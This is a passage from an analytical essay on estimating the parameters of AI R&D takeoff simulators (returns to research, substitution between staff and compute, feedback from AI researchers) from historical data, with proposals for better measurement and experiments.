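A fit to past totals would do no better, because staff and compute both rose every year. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and experiment compute 3.3-fold, both close to the published figures, then after five years staff would have grown about 98-fold and compute about 391-fold. With equal weights at the start, research effort would have grown 156-fold if η is 0.5, 195-fold if η is 1, and 244-fold if η is infinite.

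Over the same five years, software that improved threefold a year became 243 times as efficient. Dividing the logarithm of that growth by the logarithm of the growth in effort gives r = 1.09, 1.04 or 1.00 in the three cases. The simulator can therefore fit the data with any of the three elasticities by changing r by less than 10%, which is far too small a change to detect. Yet the forecasts differ greatly between the three cases when AI raises research labour a hundredfold.

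The weight w matters more than its small effect on r suggests. Let η = 1, hold experiment compute fixed, and let AI do the research, so that labour grows in proportion to A. Effort then grows as A^w, and the research law becomes

growth rate of A = constant · A^(λw − β)

Progress accelerates only if λw > β, or equivalently r · w > 1. The table gives r · w for the two spending shares and the lowest and highest headline rates of software progress that Cunningham and colleagues list for training. Staff and compute grow as before.

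| Yearly growth in software efficiency | w = 0.33 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| 10× | 0.70 | 1.90 |

Only one of the four combinations gives an acceleration. The calculation is conservative in assuming that better software only increases the number of AI researchers. If it also makes each of them more capable, so that each 1% rise in A is worth 2% more labour, all four figures double and two more combinations reach or exceed 1. No series in the record measures how much labour a 1% rise in A is worth.

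Longer data series help less than one might expect. Douglas and Verstyuk have decades of American data on computing and research staff, but they note that autocorrelated annual observations over that span are a small sample. They also had to assume that AI received a constant share of all computing. That assumption is questionable because, by their own figures, the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

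### Output that nobody measures directly

Analysts usually infer software efficiency gains from the part of AI progress that extra compute does not explain, and the results vary by task. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compiled efficiency doubling times of 15 to 16 months for image recognition, about 8 months for training language models, 4 to 6 months for translation, and 25 days for the video game Dota. The cost of running a language model of given performance halved about every 3.6 months, though cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for some of that. For language models, Forethought settled on six months, which is a reasonable compromise between 8 and about 4 but was not measured directly.

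Douglas and Verstyuk's series show the same problem over a longer period. AI papers and patents double about every ten years, while their index of performance on machine-learning benchmarks doubles every two and a half to three. The inputs are the same, so the choice of output measure alone changes r by a factor of three or four.

The other difficulty is showing that research input has any effect on output. If λ = 0, software improves at a rate that does not depend on how much research anyone does. Erdil and colleagues regard rejecting λ = 0 as the minimum requirement for any input series, and report that the available series often fail to meet it. They can reject it for Stockfish (p = 0.004) but not for American productivity data (p = 0.13).

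Erdil and colleagues also fitted both versions to the first 80% of the Stockfish record and scored them on the rest. The version with research input gave the later data about 16 times the probability that the other version did, which is modest support from 255 readings. They placed the cutoff after a jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to evaluate positions with a neural network. With an earlier cutoff, the comparison would have depended mainly on which version allowed for large jumps.

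Stockfish is the best case. For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had one average growth rate each and measured input by counting authors on published papers. The table gives their estimates, with standard errors for Stockfish and 90% intervals for the others. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a logical formula can be true, and linear programming finds the best plan under linear constraints.

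| Field | Data on efficiency | λ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 255 readings | 0.39 (0.08) | 0.83 (0.15) |
| Computer vision | One growth rate, 2012–2022 | 1.41 (0.29–6.0) | 1.44 (0.82–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | One growth rate, 2015–2019 | 1.48 (0.27–6.7) | 1.58 (0.46–3.7) |
| SAT solvers | One growth rate, 1997–2018 | 2.14 (0.39–11.3) | 3.54 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | One growth rate, 1998–2018 | 1.26 (0.22–5.8) | 1.08 (0.25–3.1) |

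One growth rate gives little information about λ, as the wide intervals show. The SAT figure is the weakest because it rests on another study's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, from which Erdil and colleagues inferred that efficiency doubled every two years, as hardware did. For language models, Tadepalli cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate that r is 1.89, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. Most of these ranges include 1, the threshold for acceleration when compute is not a constraint.

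In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the growth rate of efficiency exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress becomes self-sustaining, while knowing the other five inputs would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, but 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth produced one. These shares depend on the ranges that Tadepalli chose, but the ranking of the inputs is more trustworthy than the estimate that 49% of all draws produce an explosion.

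### A feedback too weak to see

The parameter m, which governs the feedback, affects the data only once AI does a noticeable share of research. Whitfill and Wu treated AI's contribution before 2025 as zero. Under that assumption, the data provide less than two years of evidence about m.

The effect would be hard to detect even if it were large. If AI doubled effective research labour for a year while compute stayed the same, software progress would be 12% to 18% faster, depending on η, assuming λ = 0.4 and equal weights. Software that normally triples in efficiency each year would then be 14% to 21% more efficient at the end of that year than otherwise. Published estimates of a single year's growth range from threefold to tenfold, so an effect of this size would fall within their uncertainty.

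Cunningham and colleagues avoid fitting a time series. They measure AI capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number, and multiply three quantities:

- the returns to research, r, which they take to be 1 because software efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year;
- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the index;
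- the number of points gained when the logarithm of software efficiency rises by 1, which they estimate at 6.5.

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1, so each extra point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, and the earlier model's benefit was close to zero. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is (log 4)/16, or about 9% a point. Since this is below 15%, they conclude that the feedback is probably not yet self-sustaining, though they think it is getting stronger.

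The threshold and the 9% gain per point could each change enough to reverse that conclusion. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold while research effort still tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9%. The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. Technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% a point. An average over 16 points also hides any recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 17% a point, above even the higher threshold.

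Their other inputs are changing too. If the compute that runs coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, as OpenAI reports, total research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r. The size of the effect depends on that compute's share of spending, which no laboratory publishes. The calculation is useful mainly because it reduces the question to a few numbers that laboratories could measure.

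### Change beyond the data

A simulator can also fit the whole record and still have the wrong equations for what comes next. An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues gives an example. The usual convention defines capability as C = A · T, so better software always helps. An alternative is

C = min(A, T) · T

In the second formula, better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available training compute, T. Both formulas give the same capability in every year as long as T is at least as large as A. If T then stops growing, capability rises without limit as A improves under the first formula but stops at T² under the second.

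There is some evidence for the second kind of formula. According to Tadepalli's summary, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language models with and without particular innovations and found that efficiency improved 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 came from changes that would help at any scale. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to ever larger models because they expected ever more compute. If compute were fixed, they might look for and find other algorithms. We can't tell from the historical record, because training compute has grown throughout.

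Progress may also depend on a part of the work that AI does not improve. Suppose two steps of training each take half the compute. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, total compute falls only to 0.505 of its old level, a gain of 1.98 times. Software efficiency then accelerates for a while and stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Early data from a spurt would look like the start of an explosion.

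Even if the research law is right, a forecast depends on λ once AI multiplies research labour. The earlier pairs, for example, had explosion times from one year to 22 years. The simulator's forecasts have this weakness in addition to the uncertainty about η and w.

### Variation that would identify the parameters

The most useful data would come from times when one input changed sharply and the others did not. A late delivery of chips changes compute without changing staff, and the departure of a research team does the reverse. The cause of the change should also be unrelated to research prospects. If a laboratory buys chips because it has a promising idea, the correlation between compute and progress will be misleading.

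A panel of laboratories would provide more such changes than a single total for the industry, but laboratories learn from one another, so four of them would not give four independent histories. Whitfill and Wu could do little with 27 observations, and measuring each year better would add more than simply including more years. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish staff numbers that separate researchers from other employees, the compute used for experiments and for running AI researchers, total research spending with a matching price index, and the training compute of models since 2024.

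Cunningham and colleagues also suggest experiments inside laboratories that give teams random amounts of labour and compute. Three comparisons would in principle be enough to estimate the research effort part of the simulator:

1. Double both inputs. Effort doubles whatever w and η are, so progress speeds up by 2^λ, which gives λ.
2. Double labour alone.
3. Double compute alone. Together with the second comparison and the value of λ, this gives w and η.

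Small changes in labour leave η poorly determined, as the table of substitution showed, so a tenfold change would be better. With λ = 0.4 and equal weights, a tenfold change would speed up progress by 27% if η is 0.5 and by 58% if η is 1. If the progress of similar teams varies by about 50%, telling those two cases apart reliably would take roughly 80 teams in each group. Few laboratories could afford that with human researchers, but a laboratory could vary the number of AI agents instead. Cunningham and colleagues propose this as a cheaper version, and a survey asking research managers the same three questions as the cheapest. But the survey would collect opinions, and self-reports about AI have been unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up.

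Short trials also measure only immediate effects, so they can't measure β, because ideas get harder to find over years, not weeks. β would still have to be calculated from the trial's λ and the r given by the longer record.

Finally, the analyst can publish a forecast before each new reading and score it afterwards. Suppose software efficiency triples every year in one version of the simulator, while in another its growth rate rises by 20% every year. The second version would predict software 1.2 times as efficient as the first after one year, twice as efficient after two, and 4.5 times after three. If estimates of efficiency are typically wrong by a factor of two, it would take about three years to tell the versions apart. That may be too slow if the acceleration is real, but unlike refitting to past data, it tests the simulator on data that could not have influenced it.

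### Whether to do the fit

The fit would rule out some parameter sets. If staff and compute grew as above and counted equally, software would have become only 1.3 times as efficient each year with r = 0.25, roughly the value for the American economy, and 68 times as efficient with r = 4. Setting aside progress that does not depend on scale, every estimate for language models lies between those extremes. The fit would also reject combinations that look reasonable one parameter at a time, such as strong feedback together with a high λ and no visible speed-up since 2025. Takeoff simulators that take their parameters from separate sources do not check whether those parameters fit the data together.

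Fitting the simulator would also show which parameter values are mostly guesses. An analyst who sets η to 0.61 may appear to have measured it. Printing the prior and posterior side by side would show that the data had barely changed the distribution for η, which would help a laboratory or government decide what to measure next.

The case against the fit is that readers would remember the interval and forget its assumptions. If the analyst uses threefold growth in software, the arithmetic above puts r between 0.92 and 1.20, depending on w. Tenfold growth puts it between 1.9 and 2.5. Two careful analysts could therefore publish narrow intervals that do not overlap, and both could pass every calibration test, because those tests use histories from each analyst's own simulator. A posterior for the date of an explosion would be worse, because it would combine a well-determined r with values of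 η, w and m that came mostly from the prior, but would look like a finding from data.

This is a reason not to report a single date, though the simulator can still be fitted. The analyst can treat the choice of software series as another uncertain input, with its own prior, so that the posterior covers both groups of values. The analyst can then report separate forecasts for η = 0.5, 1 and a large value, and for capability formulas with and without a limit set by training compute. If the forecasts with compute held fixed range from a quick stall to an explosion within a few years, that range is the result to publish.
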